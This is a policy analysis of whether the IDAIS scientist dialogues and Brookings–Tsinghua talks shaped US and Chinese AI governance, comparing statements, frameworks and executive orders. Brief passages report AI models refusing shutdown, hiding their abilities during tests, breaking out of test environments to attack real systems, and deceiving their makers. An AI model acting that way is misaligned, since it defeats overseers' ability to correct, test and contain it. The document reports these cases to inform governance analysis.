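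There is evidence that the scientists were not trying to please Beijing when they dropped loss of control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American group that campaigns about the danger. If China's leader could say this in public, Chinese scientists probably had little to fear from repeating it. The participants may have been more concerned about Washington's reaction, or they may have thought cyberattacks were more urgent.

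Focusing on third parties should make cooperation easier. A government that protects its hospitals from hackers benefits even if its rival does nothing, much like the Brazilian mayors who sent out tax reminders. Delaying a powerful model still risks letting the rival get ahead. The easier requests could also distract from the harder ones, and a government might protect its power stations while continuing to build systems it does not know how to control.

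The influence of a more acceptable statement is also harder to detect. If a government adopted one of the scientists' more unusual requests, such as devoting a third of research budgets to safety, that would be much better evidence of influence.

### Who signed

IDAIS lists the signatories of its first four statements. The table sorts them first by where their main institution was at the time, then by the kind of work they did.

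| | Oxford | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By country** | | | | |
| China | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| United States | 6 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Canada | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Elsewhere, or an international body | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **By role** | | | | |
| Universities and research institutes | 15 | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| Companies and investors | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
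| Organisers of the dialogues | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Think tanks, officials, former officials and others | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| **Total** | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |

The numbers are slightly uncertain because the organisers' lists differ by one name for Beijing and two for Venice, and because some people have several jobs. Tang Jie, for example, is a Tsinghua professor and chief scientist of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and counts here as company staff.

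The 106 signatures came from 58 people, and six of them signed all four statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Gleave and Heide. Guest and colleagues saw a benefit in having returning participants, who can build on earlier discussions. But repeated statements from largely the same people are weaker evidence that concern is spreading than they may appear. The American group also includes staff of the organisers, FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum. Without them, it falls from 11 to six in Venice and to seven in Shanghai.

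The Chinese signatories have closer ties to their government. Fu Ying, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, is a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain. She founded the Tsinghua centre that takes part in the dialogue with Brookings. Others work for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

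Two of the Shanghai signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The day after the meeting ended, CAICT's president presented a framework of safety commitments for Chinese AI companies at a conference in the same city, according to the Chinese website Secrss. The framework expanded commitments from December 2024 to cover frontier risks and international cooperation. CAICT and its partners had presumably written it before the scientists met, so it is poor evidence that the meeting influenced them, but it does show that some signatories worked close to people who write China's AI rules.

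Nobody on the four lists held a comparable position in or near the US government, and the only serving government official who signed in Venice was from Singapore. Ed Felten, who signed in Oxford, had been a deputy technology chief in the Obama White House. Dan Baer, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, was an ambassador under Obama. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also signed in Venice, had worked in the White House and later served on California's Supreme Court. All three can explain how Washington works and probably know whom to call, but their experience in Democratic administrations may give them little influence with the Trump administration.

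Company scientists also signed as individuals. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic each signed at least once. None of the four lists includes current staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Several signatories work for AI companies and others have founded them, although Gardels argued that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside can restrain the companies. Company scientists' signatures may be more informative than a professor's because the proposed rules would cost their employers money, but the signatures do not commit the employers to anything.

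### Objections to the dialogues

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who support these meetings or have attended them for years. One problem is that participants are self-selected. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to invite people who want to solve the problem and will engage constructively, which tends to exclude anyone who thinks the problem is imaginary. Yann LeCun, who dismisses the fear of losing control of AI, has signed none of the first four statements.

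The statements are evidence that some of the most distinguished AI scientists in both countries fear a catastrophe, but not that AI scientists in general do. That may be enough to correct an official who believes that nobody in China takes the danger seriously. A survey of researchers at leading Chinese and American companies would give officials a better idea of how common the concern is.

Guest and colleagues also warn that the Chinese participants may not be free to say what they think. The full texts from Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London do not mention military use of AI or American restrictions on chip sales, subjects on which the Chinese government has strong views. The organisers may have left them out to keep the discussion on safety, as the guide recommends, or participants may have known they could not agree, so the omission is not evidence of agreement.

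Foreigners may learn the Chinese government's position from a scientist who repeats it, but it is harder to tell whether the scientist believes it. The Oxford statement is probably the best evidence of the scientists' own views, because its four Chinese signatories warned about loss of control nearly three years before Xi's remarks in July 2026. The same warning given after those remarks is weaker evidence, because the scientist may only be repeating the government's position.

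Participants might share technical knowledge that helps a rival build more powerful AI. Guest and colleagues take this risk seriously because research on making a model safe often overlaps with research on making it more capable. Employers who fear leaks might also stop their scientists from attending. The guide suggests rules against sharing technical details and a focus on general ideas. The published statements contain policy proposals and nothing that would help an engineer build a better model. They don't show what participants discuss informally, but American and Chinese researchers already read each other's papers, so the additional risk is probably small unless company staff reveal unpublished work.

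Warning officials about powerful AI could also encourage them to pursue it. Guest and colleagues say they have repeatedly seen such warnings make people more interested in building it quickly. The London statement seems particularly likely to have this effect, because a defence official who reads that AI can do in hours what takes expert programmers weeks might order better defences, or might ask why the country's own hackers do not have it yet.

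The meetings may lend legitimacy to people who do not deserve it. Michael Dumper came to feel like a "useful idiot" at meetings on Jerusalem, and American scientists could similarly help China's government look responsible without getting anything in return. They could also lose influence at home. Guest and colleagues point out that the Johnson administration avoided Pugwash because it feared accusations of dealing with communist stooges, and that Cyrus Eaton's money damaged the conferences' reputation in the United States. In China, officials might distrust IDAIS because much of its money comes from American foundations.

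Guest and colleagues reply that an AI disaster could harm everyone, so governments benefit from sharing safety concerns even with a rival. They add that the United States has often talked to adversaries about common dangers. This is a good defence of holding the meetings, but critics can reasonably ask what each side does afterwards. If Chinese officials keep hosting the scientists and praising their work while ignoring their requests, the meetings will have done more for the government's image than for safety. The same would be true if American officials praised the statements and did nothing.

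## Comparing the scientists' statements with official documents

Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the IDAIS founders, said in 2024 that many governments had used the scientists' statements in forming policy, but he did not name any document. Outsiders can check his claim by looking for the scientists' ideas in laws, standards and speeches. Since 2023, the concerns expressed in Chinese official texts have become much more like the scientists' own. The statements may have contributed to this change, but Chinese officials and their domestic advisers had often used the most similar wording before the scientists did.

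### How to compare the texts

A researcher takes one idea from a scientists' statement, such as a rule against AI systems copying themselves, and looks for it in official texts. The researcher then checks whether the official text came later, how close the wording is, and where else the officials could have found the idea.

Similar wording in a later official text is, by itself, weak evidence that a scientists' statement influenced it. Suppose that before reading the text, we think there is a 30% chance of influence, and that similar wording would appear in 80% of cases with influence and 50% of cases without it. Out of 100 such cases, we would expect similar wording in 24 of the 30 with influence and 35 of the 70 without it. Finding similar wording would therefore raise the probability of influence from 30% to only about 41% (24 out of 59).

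A citation is much more informative. If someone who drafted the text is 20 times more likely to cite the scientists when they influenced it than when they didn't, a citation raises the probability of influence from 41% to about 93%. The table includes two other cases, and all the numbers are invented.

| What the researcher finds | Chance of finding it with influence | Chance without influence | Probability of influence, starting from 30% |
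|---|---|---|---|
| Similar wording in a later text | 80% | 50% | 41% |
| Similar wording that officials already used before the statement | 80% | 75% | 31% |
| An unusual request in a later text | 20% | 1% | 90% |
| Similar wording, plus a drafter's citation | 80%, with a citation 20 times likelier | 50% | 93% |

The Oxford signatories' demand that developers spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety is an unusual request of this kind. If no government adopts it, the probability that the signatories influence governments falls only to about 26%, because governments reject most expensive requests, even from people they listen to.

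A researcher also should not count every matching phrase as separate evidence. If ministries repeat a phrase from their president's speech in ten documents, the researcher needs to explain only how the phrase got into the speech.

### Two published comparisons

Two groups of researchers have compared what Americans and Chinese say about AI risk, though neither tried to measure the influence of the dialogues.

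Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, searched for Chinese terms such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment", and for statements about extreme risks by American policymakers and congressional witnesses. They found prominent people in both countries who worried about AI escaping human control. But they looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their findings show that such statements exist, not how common they are. They also say that their search was not systematic. They do not mention any connection between the statements and the dialogues.

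*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the more thorough comparison. It covers 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them line by line, sorted 430 passages by subject, and graded the overlap between the two countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

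The overlap on risks was strongest for fairly ordinary problems, namely unreliable systems and users who can't find out how a system works. It was moderate for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China about AI that copies itself or evades oversight, but much more discussion of it in the United States. Overlap was weak on privacy and on several ways of governing AI, including liability and disclosure of information.

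Similar words were sometimes used for different concerns, so only counting mentions of a topic such as chemicals would miss the difference. CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry, tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, but it classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials wanted to know whether AI made chemical and biological weapons easier to build than the internet already did.

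The overlap was not greatest on the dangers that IDAIS participants talk about most, although it should have been if IDAIS had been shaping policy in both countries. But this is hardly a fair test of IDAIS's influence, because the researchers collected the documents a month after the second IDAIS meeting.

The grades also depend on the judgement of two of the researchers, who graded each overlap and settled disagreements by discussion. The team did not formally measure how consistently it had sorted the passages. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive branch documents, and many of those 161 came from one order that President Trump later cancelled.

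Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and thanks Conor McGurk, one of its founders, for comments on a draft. The paper also recommends a topic for future IDAIS meetings. Its authors therefore had some incentive to find common ground, although they also listed the subjects where they found little.

### What Chinese officials said first

Putting the two sets of texts in order shows how often the Chinese government or its advisers moved before the scientists did.

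| Date | IDAIS scientists | Chinese officials and official bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | Ethical norms require AI to stay under human control |
| 18 July 2023 | | The UN ambassador asks for a "stop button" |
| 20 October 2023 | | The Global AI Governance Initiative proposes testing by level of risk |
| 31 October 2023 | Oxford: register powerful models and be able to shut them down | |
| February 2024 | | A safety standard mentions AI that deceives people or copies itself |
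| March 2024 | Beijing: five red lines, including on copying and deception | |
| July 2024 | | Party leaders call for a system to supervise AI safety |
| September 2024 | Venice: emergency plans and safety cases | First AI Safety Governance Framework |
| July 2025 | Shanghai: evidence that models deceive their makers | Global AI Governance Action Plan |
| September 2025 | | Second framework, with more on loss of control |
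| April 2026 | London: cyber and biological attacks | |
| July 2026 | | Xi Jinping calls for measures against loss of control |
| September 2026 | | Third framework |

The phrase "stop button" comes from Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, whom MIRI quotes telling the Security Council that people must be able to press it "at critical moments". The Oxford signatories asked for rapid shutdown procedures three months later. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, briefed the Council in the same month as Zhang's speech and warned that AI could cause human extinction. So at least one Chinese scientist with these fears had an official audience before IDAIS existed.

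In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's foreign ministry supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. Nearly a year later, the Venice signatories proposed an international body of AI safety authorities. They may have chosen a request that they knew one of the two governments was likely to accept.

The phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" is older still, and appeared in ethical norms that the science ministry published in 2021, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who later signed IDAIS statements, chaired the advisory body that wrote the norms. Fu Ying, another later signatory, had led work in 2019 on principles that called for AI to be safe and controllable. When Chinese leaders use such phrases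 now, they are using the language of their own bureaucracy, so the second row of the first table is the best guide to what their use of these phrases proves.

In a February 2024 standard, TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, told companies to be cautious about models able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The Beijing red lines forbid much the same behaviour, but TC260 published its standard about ten days before the scientists met. Comparing the red lines only with later Chinese texts could easily give the false impression that the scientists had put these ideas into official language. The committee and the scientists could have taken the ideas from the same research.

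Zhang's claim that China's government had used the statements could plausibly refer to this standard too, because it came four months after the Oxford meeting. But the Oxford signatories had only asked governments to define red lines and had not listed these behaviours themselves. Siddiqui and colleagues add that TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of the standard and removed the reference from a later draft within months.

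### Chinese texts since 2024

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise and regulate AI safety. MIRI quotes *The Economist*, which considered this the clearest sign yet that Xi took the "doomers' concerns" seriously. Singer and colleagues are more cautious. The Party's official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, though an official in Jiangsu province later wrote about keeping general-purpose models under control. The Committee did not say which risks it meant, so its decision does not show that the scientists had persuaded it.

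TC260 is more specific in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to risks and countermeasures published every September since 2024. The framework is not binding, but ministries can turn parts of it into rules. The first version came out in the same month as the Venice meeting, so it is very unlikely to draw on the Venice proposals.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the 2025 revision covered much more of what worries the IDAIS scientists. TC260 warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It put human control first in a new list of principles, and suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor who wrote a Chinese explanation of the revision, said the revision had brought existential risks into policy.

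There is good evidence here that official language changed, but the source of the change is less clear. The revision came two months after the Shanghai meeting, but "one-click control" is closer to Zhang Jun's 2023 stop button than to anything new in the Shanghai statement. Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters thanked government-linked technical institutes, laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. IDAIS signatories work at institutions like these and may have contributed through them, but they could have done so even if IDAIS had never met.

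The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is weaker evidence of influence. It proposes emergency plans, sharing information about threats, and safety tests whose results countries would accept from each other. Some of this resembles the Venice proposals of ten months earlier, so influence is possible. The Shanghai meeting can't have been the source, because it ended the day before the plan came out. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, points out that the World AI Conference issued the plan, rather than the central government, and that nobody named an agency to carry it out.

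#### Experts who briefed the leadership

China's leaders also hear from experts at home. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo (the Party's 24 most senior officials) on AI. At the World AI Conference that July, he warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes a very similar point, stating that AI has begun to improve itself and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of its development will go beyond human anticipation and control. The Beijing signatories had also worried about self-improvement, but Zheng's wording is closer to the preface. Concordia AI gives Zheng's words in English, so the resemblance might be weaker in the original Chinese. Concordia AI also doesn't report what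 Zheng told the Politburo. Zheng's briefing is still a serious alternative to IDAIS as an explanation for the passage, because it reached the top of the Party directly.

Two leading IDAIS scientists also had some access at that level. Shortly before the same conference, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. The official summary of the meeting contains only general remarks about balancing development and safety. Chen would not have needed IDAIS to arrange a meeting with Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yao, a Turing Award winner.

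#### A match that does show copying

In his July 2026 speech, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Two months later, TC260 listed the same four measures in the same order and ended with the same aim. The committee probably copied Xi, unless both used an earlier Party text. No official document matches an IDAIS statement nearly this closely.

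*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading AI safety researcher joked that the comments on safety in Xi's speech "could have been written by me". But nobody has published a draft or memo showing whose advice Xi's speechwriters used.

The 2026 framework attributes some of its warnings to industry reports. A box on unexpected behaviour cites these reports for cases in which models refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. The Shanghai signatories had described worrying experiments a year earlier, but the box does not cite them. This is some evidence against IDAIS having influenced the framework, although the framework may have sources it doesn't mention.

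Other passages reflect the government's own priorities. The drafters call the promotion of innovation their first task. They also list foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety, because these can cut off a country's supply of chips. The IDAIS scientists have mostly avoided the subject of export controls. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a report on the launch by the state news agency Xinhua, says that the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of China's internet regulator helped to write the framework under the regulator's guidance. It traces the earlier versions to the government's 2023 initiative and does not mention the scientists' dialogues.

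In one new passage, TC260 comes closer to what the scientists want by calling for work on shared rules for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. This goes a little beyond acknowledging the danger, but the committee does not say what the rules should forbid or who should agree to them.

#### The same phrase for a different idea

The origin of the term "global public good" is hard to trace. The Venice signatories used it in September 2024 to argue that every country benefits from AI safety. But Xue Lan had led the drafting of a paper on AI safety as a global public good, which several Chinese institutions published that July. The idea was thus circulating in China before the scientists met in Venice.

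Premier Li Qiang also used similar words in 2025, but about AI itself. He meant that developing countries should have access to the technology, not that everyone should pay for safety. A search for the phrase would therefore turn up Li's speech as an apparent success for IDAIS, but anyone who read the speech probably wouldn't count it as one.

#### How much the words matter

Some observers doubt that the new language reflects the government's main concerns. Graylin talked to people close to Chinese regulators in Shanghai in 2026 and concluded that "safety" still mostly meant controlling information. Most laboratories treated safety as a matter of following the rules. Graylin expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress, but thought cooperation against criminals and terrorists had better prospects. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to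 Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly says that many academic debates about AI seem to have had limited influence on Chinese policy.

Events after the first framework support them. TC260 listed the standards needed to put the framework into practice, and by October 2025 some of those on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect. The government had worried about such content for years. China can turn advice into binding rules quickly, but it started with the rules its leaders already wanted.

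Singer and colleagues attribute more influence to the scientists. They wrote in a 2025 paper that a speech by Xi might reflect the influence of the experts behind CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Yao, Xue and Fu are among those experts, and all three have signed IDAIS statements. Guest, one of the paper's three authors, also helped to write the 2023 guide for organisers of such dialogues.

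Even if these experts influenced Xi, IDAIS may not have. Xue advised the government before the dialogues began, Fu had been a vice foreign minister, and Yao was already China's most honoured computer scientist. IDAIS could still have helped by letting them tell officials that eminent foreigners agreed with them. A memo in which one of them made that argument would be far better evidence than another similarity in wording between an IDAIS statement and an official document. For now, the Chinese documents are good evidence that official language changed, fair evidence that some IDAIS signatories helped to change it, and weak evidence that the IDAIS meetings did.

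### American policy before and after 2025

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, the day before the date on the Oxford statement. The order required developers to notify the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological data. This closely matches the Oxford signatories' proposal that governments register powerful models, but American officials must have finished the order without reading the scientists' statement.

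Yoshua Bengio, a founder of IDAIS, testified to a US Senate committee in July 2023 and warned that people could lose control of AI within a few years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified too. Bengio could therefore reach American lawmakers without a dialogue or any Chinese scientists.

In February 2024, US Representative Don Beyer said that as long as thoughtful people like Hinton worried about human extinction, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that." Influence is easy to establish when a politician names a scientist as a reason for concern, but Beyer named a Western scientist, and he spoke a few weeks before the Beijing meeting.

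American policy changed in 2025. Trump cancelled Biden's order, and Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that much stayed the same, including export controls on chips and a limited willingness to talk to China. But the two countries' official language on safety moved in opposite directions, although scientists from both had signed the same statements. This suggests that domestic politics had a much larger effect than the dialogues.

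The American government took up one of the scientists' subjects again on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order, six weeks after the London meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its main parts. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The Treasury is to set up a centre where government and companies coordinate how they find and fix security flaws.

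The London signatories had also wanted defenders to get early access to new models. But they asked for a legal agreement under which dangerous hacking abilities would trigger tests and delay a release. Trump's order explicitly rules out compulsory licences and, as Tanner and colleagues note, does not mention testing. A simpler explanation for the overlap is that officials and scientists were both reacting to models that had become much better at hacking.

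Trump's other decisions that summer had less in common with the scientists' advice. Three days after the order, he signed a memorandum on AI and national security that told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. In July the American representative at a UN meeting on AI talked mainly about adoption, growth and liberty.

Neither Siddiqui and colleagues nor Tanner and colleagues report any American official text that cites Chinese scientists' concern as a reason for a policy. They were not looking for one, so this is only modest evidence that none exists. An American official who found the Chinese scientists convincing might also avoid citing them for fear of being called naive. Records of private briefings would be a better place to look. American policy did present China as a threat. In an order on foreign investment, Biden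 worried that American money could help "countries of concern" improve their cyber capabilities.

The theory is that acknowledgment changes what each government expects of the other. If it worked as intended, American officials would at some point say, at least in private, that Chinese concern had made them more confident that China would be careful. Their public documents contain no sign of that.

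### International texts by experts and by states

The two governments' clearest joint acknowledgment of AI risks came early, on 1 and 2 November 2023, when the United States, China and more than two dozen others endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including because people might fail to control them. They also agreed that many of the risks were "inherently international" and needed cooperation.

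The Oxford scientists published a similar warning the day before the declaration. That was almost certainly too late to influence it, because officials usually settle most of a declaration before their ministers arrive. The scientists may have raised the subject privately with their governments, but the declaration is not evidence that they did.

The Bletchley Declaration also makes the scientists' later influence harder to detect. Both governments acknowledged in it a danger of losing control of AI, so officials who later used similar language could have taken it from the declaration rather than from the scientists. The acknowledgment did not lead directly to further commitments. China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed a set of promises for developers there.

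Experts wrote many of the other well-known international texts, even when governments paid for or published them. The British government asked Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit. Ya-Qin Zhang served as a senior adviser, Zeng Yi sat on the advisory panel, and a Concordia AI employee helped write it. If the report agrees with an IDAIS statement, that may be because some of the same people worked on both.

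The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities dating from 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, includes a section on how to assess the risk of losing control. The subject is now respectable enough for a government-backed institute to publish such a list, but a government can welcome the list without funding any of the research.

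Bengio also co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which presented its first report in July 2026. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Before the meeting where they presented the report, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions about its priorities. Experts and governments considered the same list of problems but disagreed about which was most urgent. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments ranked help for countries with little AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

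The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is the best documentary evidence that an IDAIS statement influenced anyone. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. On the campaign's website, they name the Beijing statement as a precedent and attribute a proposed ban on AI that copies itself to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists.

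By the reasoning used earlier, a citation like this makes it very likely that the statement influenced campaigners, who were already looking for support. More than 300 prominent people signed the call, including Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng, so some signatories had also written the statement it cites. The signatories include 11 former heads of state and ministers. A few were serving legislators, but none of them could commit a national government.

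Governments had not reached the agreement by early December 2026. The documents therefore provide evidence that the scientists' ideas entered official language, mainly in China, but not that their statements led to a government commitment. The main new international body that year had different priorities. In July, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. The founders' plans concern access to AI much more than limits on it, and Graylin describes the organization as a project to give developing countries training, computing power and data.

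## Tracing the official US–China talks on AI back to unofficial ones

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American and Chinese experts had already agreed on this in an unofficial dialogue that began in 2019. If their agreement helped produce the presidents' statement, unofficial talks on AI have influenced an official commitment as well as official language.

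### Human control of nuclear weapons

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy run the dialogue, which deals with AI in national security. The Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute fund it, and the two teams meet in neutral countries. The organisers described their results in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a few weeks before the official talks of May 2024. Both teams thought AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight. They also thought humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and be responsible for it.

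At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six terms of a glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions their two governments had already published rather than trying to write shared ones. A negotiator could use the comparison to see where the same word meant different things. None of the six terms is specifically about nuclear weapons, so the glossary probably contributed little to the Lima statement.

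The participants had access to officials. R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, on the American side, had both worked in government, and Fu Ying, who founded the Tsinghua centre, is a former vice foreign minister. The dialogue therefore meets the condition of symmetry better than IDAIS does. The organisers say they worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. But in their 2024 account and the 2026 podcast, they name no official who got the nuclear idea from them.

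Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, is the best-placed witness. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he recalls that the one sentence took more than a year to negotiate. China was wary of American proposals for reducing risk, and agreeing would set it apart from its partner Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. Sullivan calls track two talks "valuable" but does not credit them with the statement. The passage on AI safety in the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) history of Biden's China policy, which draws on his officials' accounts, does not credit them either. Officials may underrate what outsiders contributed, but the lack of credit in both sources is still some evidence that outsiders did not play a large role.

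The American government did not need to get the idea from the dialogue. In 2022 it had promised, jointly with Britain and France, to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In 2023 Sullivan announced that the United States would seek a global accord barring AI from authorising a nuclear strike without a human in the loop, as Deccan Herald reported at the time.

China's earlier position is harder to establish. It had never made such a statement before Lima, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024), but it may have held the view without announcing it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that each side already favoured human control for its own reasons, and that the diplomats negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. If so, the participants in the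 dialogue discovered an agreement that already existed.

This explanation fits Sullivan's account, in which the obstacle was suspicion, not disagreement about who should launch nuclear weapons. Chinese officials who feared a trap might have worried less after hearing from Tsinghua that American experts had accepted the same restraint for years, but nobody has publicly said this happened. The group that met in Thailand in May 2024 was also concerned with AI in nuclear command and control, according to DefenseScoop. The two governments would probably have agreed on the sentence without the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, although it may have made agreement easier.

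### Why a narrow dialogue may look more successful

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and IDAIS differ in almost every aspect of their design.

| | Brookings–Tsinghua | IDAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Security and technology experts, some of them former officials | Mostly AI scientists |
| Subject | AI in national security | Severe risks from AI in general |
| Publicity | Private discussions, with a glossary and occasional reports | A signed statement after each meeting |
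| Closest official match | A joint statement by two presidents | Chinese policy documents on loss of control |

The two groups wanted very different things from governments, which might explain why the discreet talks among security experts look more successful than the scientists' dialogues. A president can promise that humans will decide on nuclear war without giving up a weapon, paying for anything or letting in an inspector. The IDAIS scientists have asked governments to license, test and sometimes delay the most valuable technology their countries' companies own.

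Discretion lets officials adopt an idea without seeming to give in to campaigners, but it also makes success hard to prove. A private dialogue also can't create common knowledge between governments, which a public statement by scientists might. In the nuclear case, the presidents had to create it themselves.

The two dialogues' routes into the Chinese government also overlap. Fu Ying signed three of the IDAIS statements. If Fu persuaded a minister to take AI risks seriously, it would be hard to tell which dialogue was responsible.

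### Geneva and the two years after it

Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their delegations first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

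This was a discouraging result for IDAIS. Thirteen people based at Chinese institutions had signed the Beijing red lines only two months earlier, and the organisers reported that senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic. Either those officials were mostly being polite, or they did not decide what the delegation would say. The second explanation is plausible. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, with the science ministry and other agencies in support.

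Americans who dealt with China disagree about how sincere the Chinese side was. Sullivan thinks China was much less preoccupied with artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and so found the danger of losing control abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was so uninterested, because Chinese researchers follow American AI closely. If Remler is right, the scientists could not have solved the problem by explaining the danger better.

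Before the meeting, the Brookings organisers of the unofficial talks had suggested several subjects for the agenda, including military AI, attacks on hospitals and power grids, dangerous pathogens and faked videos. Yet the delegations arrived with different expectations, as Hass later complained. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is harder on the Americans, and says that both governments relied on generalists. Neither explanation suggests that the unofficial participants had much say in who went or what the delegations discussed.

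Concordia AI, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva session with producing the nuclear statement six months later. The session may have helped, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation, because by Sullivan's account the negotiation took more than a year and so must have begun before Geneva.

The two governments did not hold another session for two years. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they did not seem very interested. Unofficial meetings continued, including an IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, and by 2026 Concordia AI counted 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. That these meetings did not restart official talks during those two years suggests that meetings between scientists and scholars are not enough on their own to start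 them.

### What reopened the talks in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that the company would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had already led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump flew to Beijing in May.

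The Chinese foreign ministry announced on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed there to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no matching announcement, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Trump was less keen, telling Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

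The IDAIS scientists had met in London between these events, from 17 to 19 April, and warned about cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors. Their statement came a month before Bessent used the term "non-state actors", but it may not have prompted official concern, because the Mythos announcement ten days earlier had given scientists and officials the same reason to worry. Sullivan's article of January 2026 had already described terrorists using AI to paralyse infrastructure or make new biological weapons, and the Brookings organisers had recommended both dangers for official discussion in 2024.

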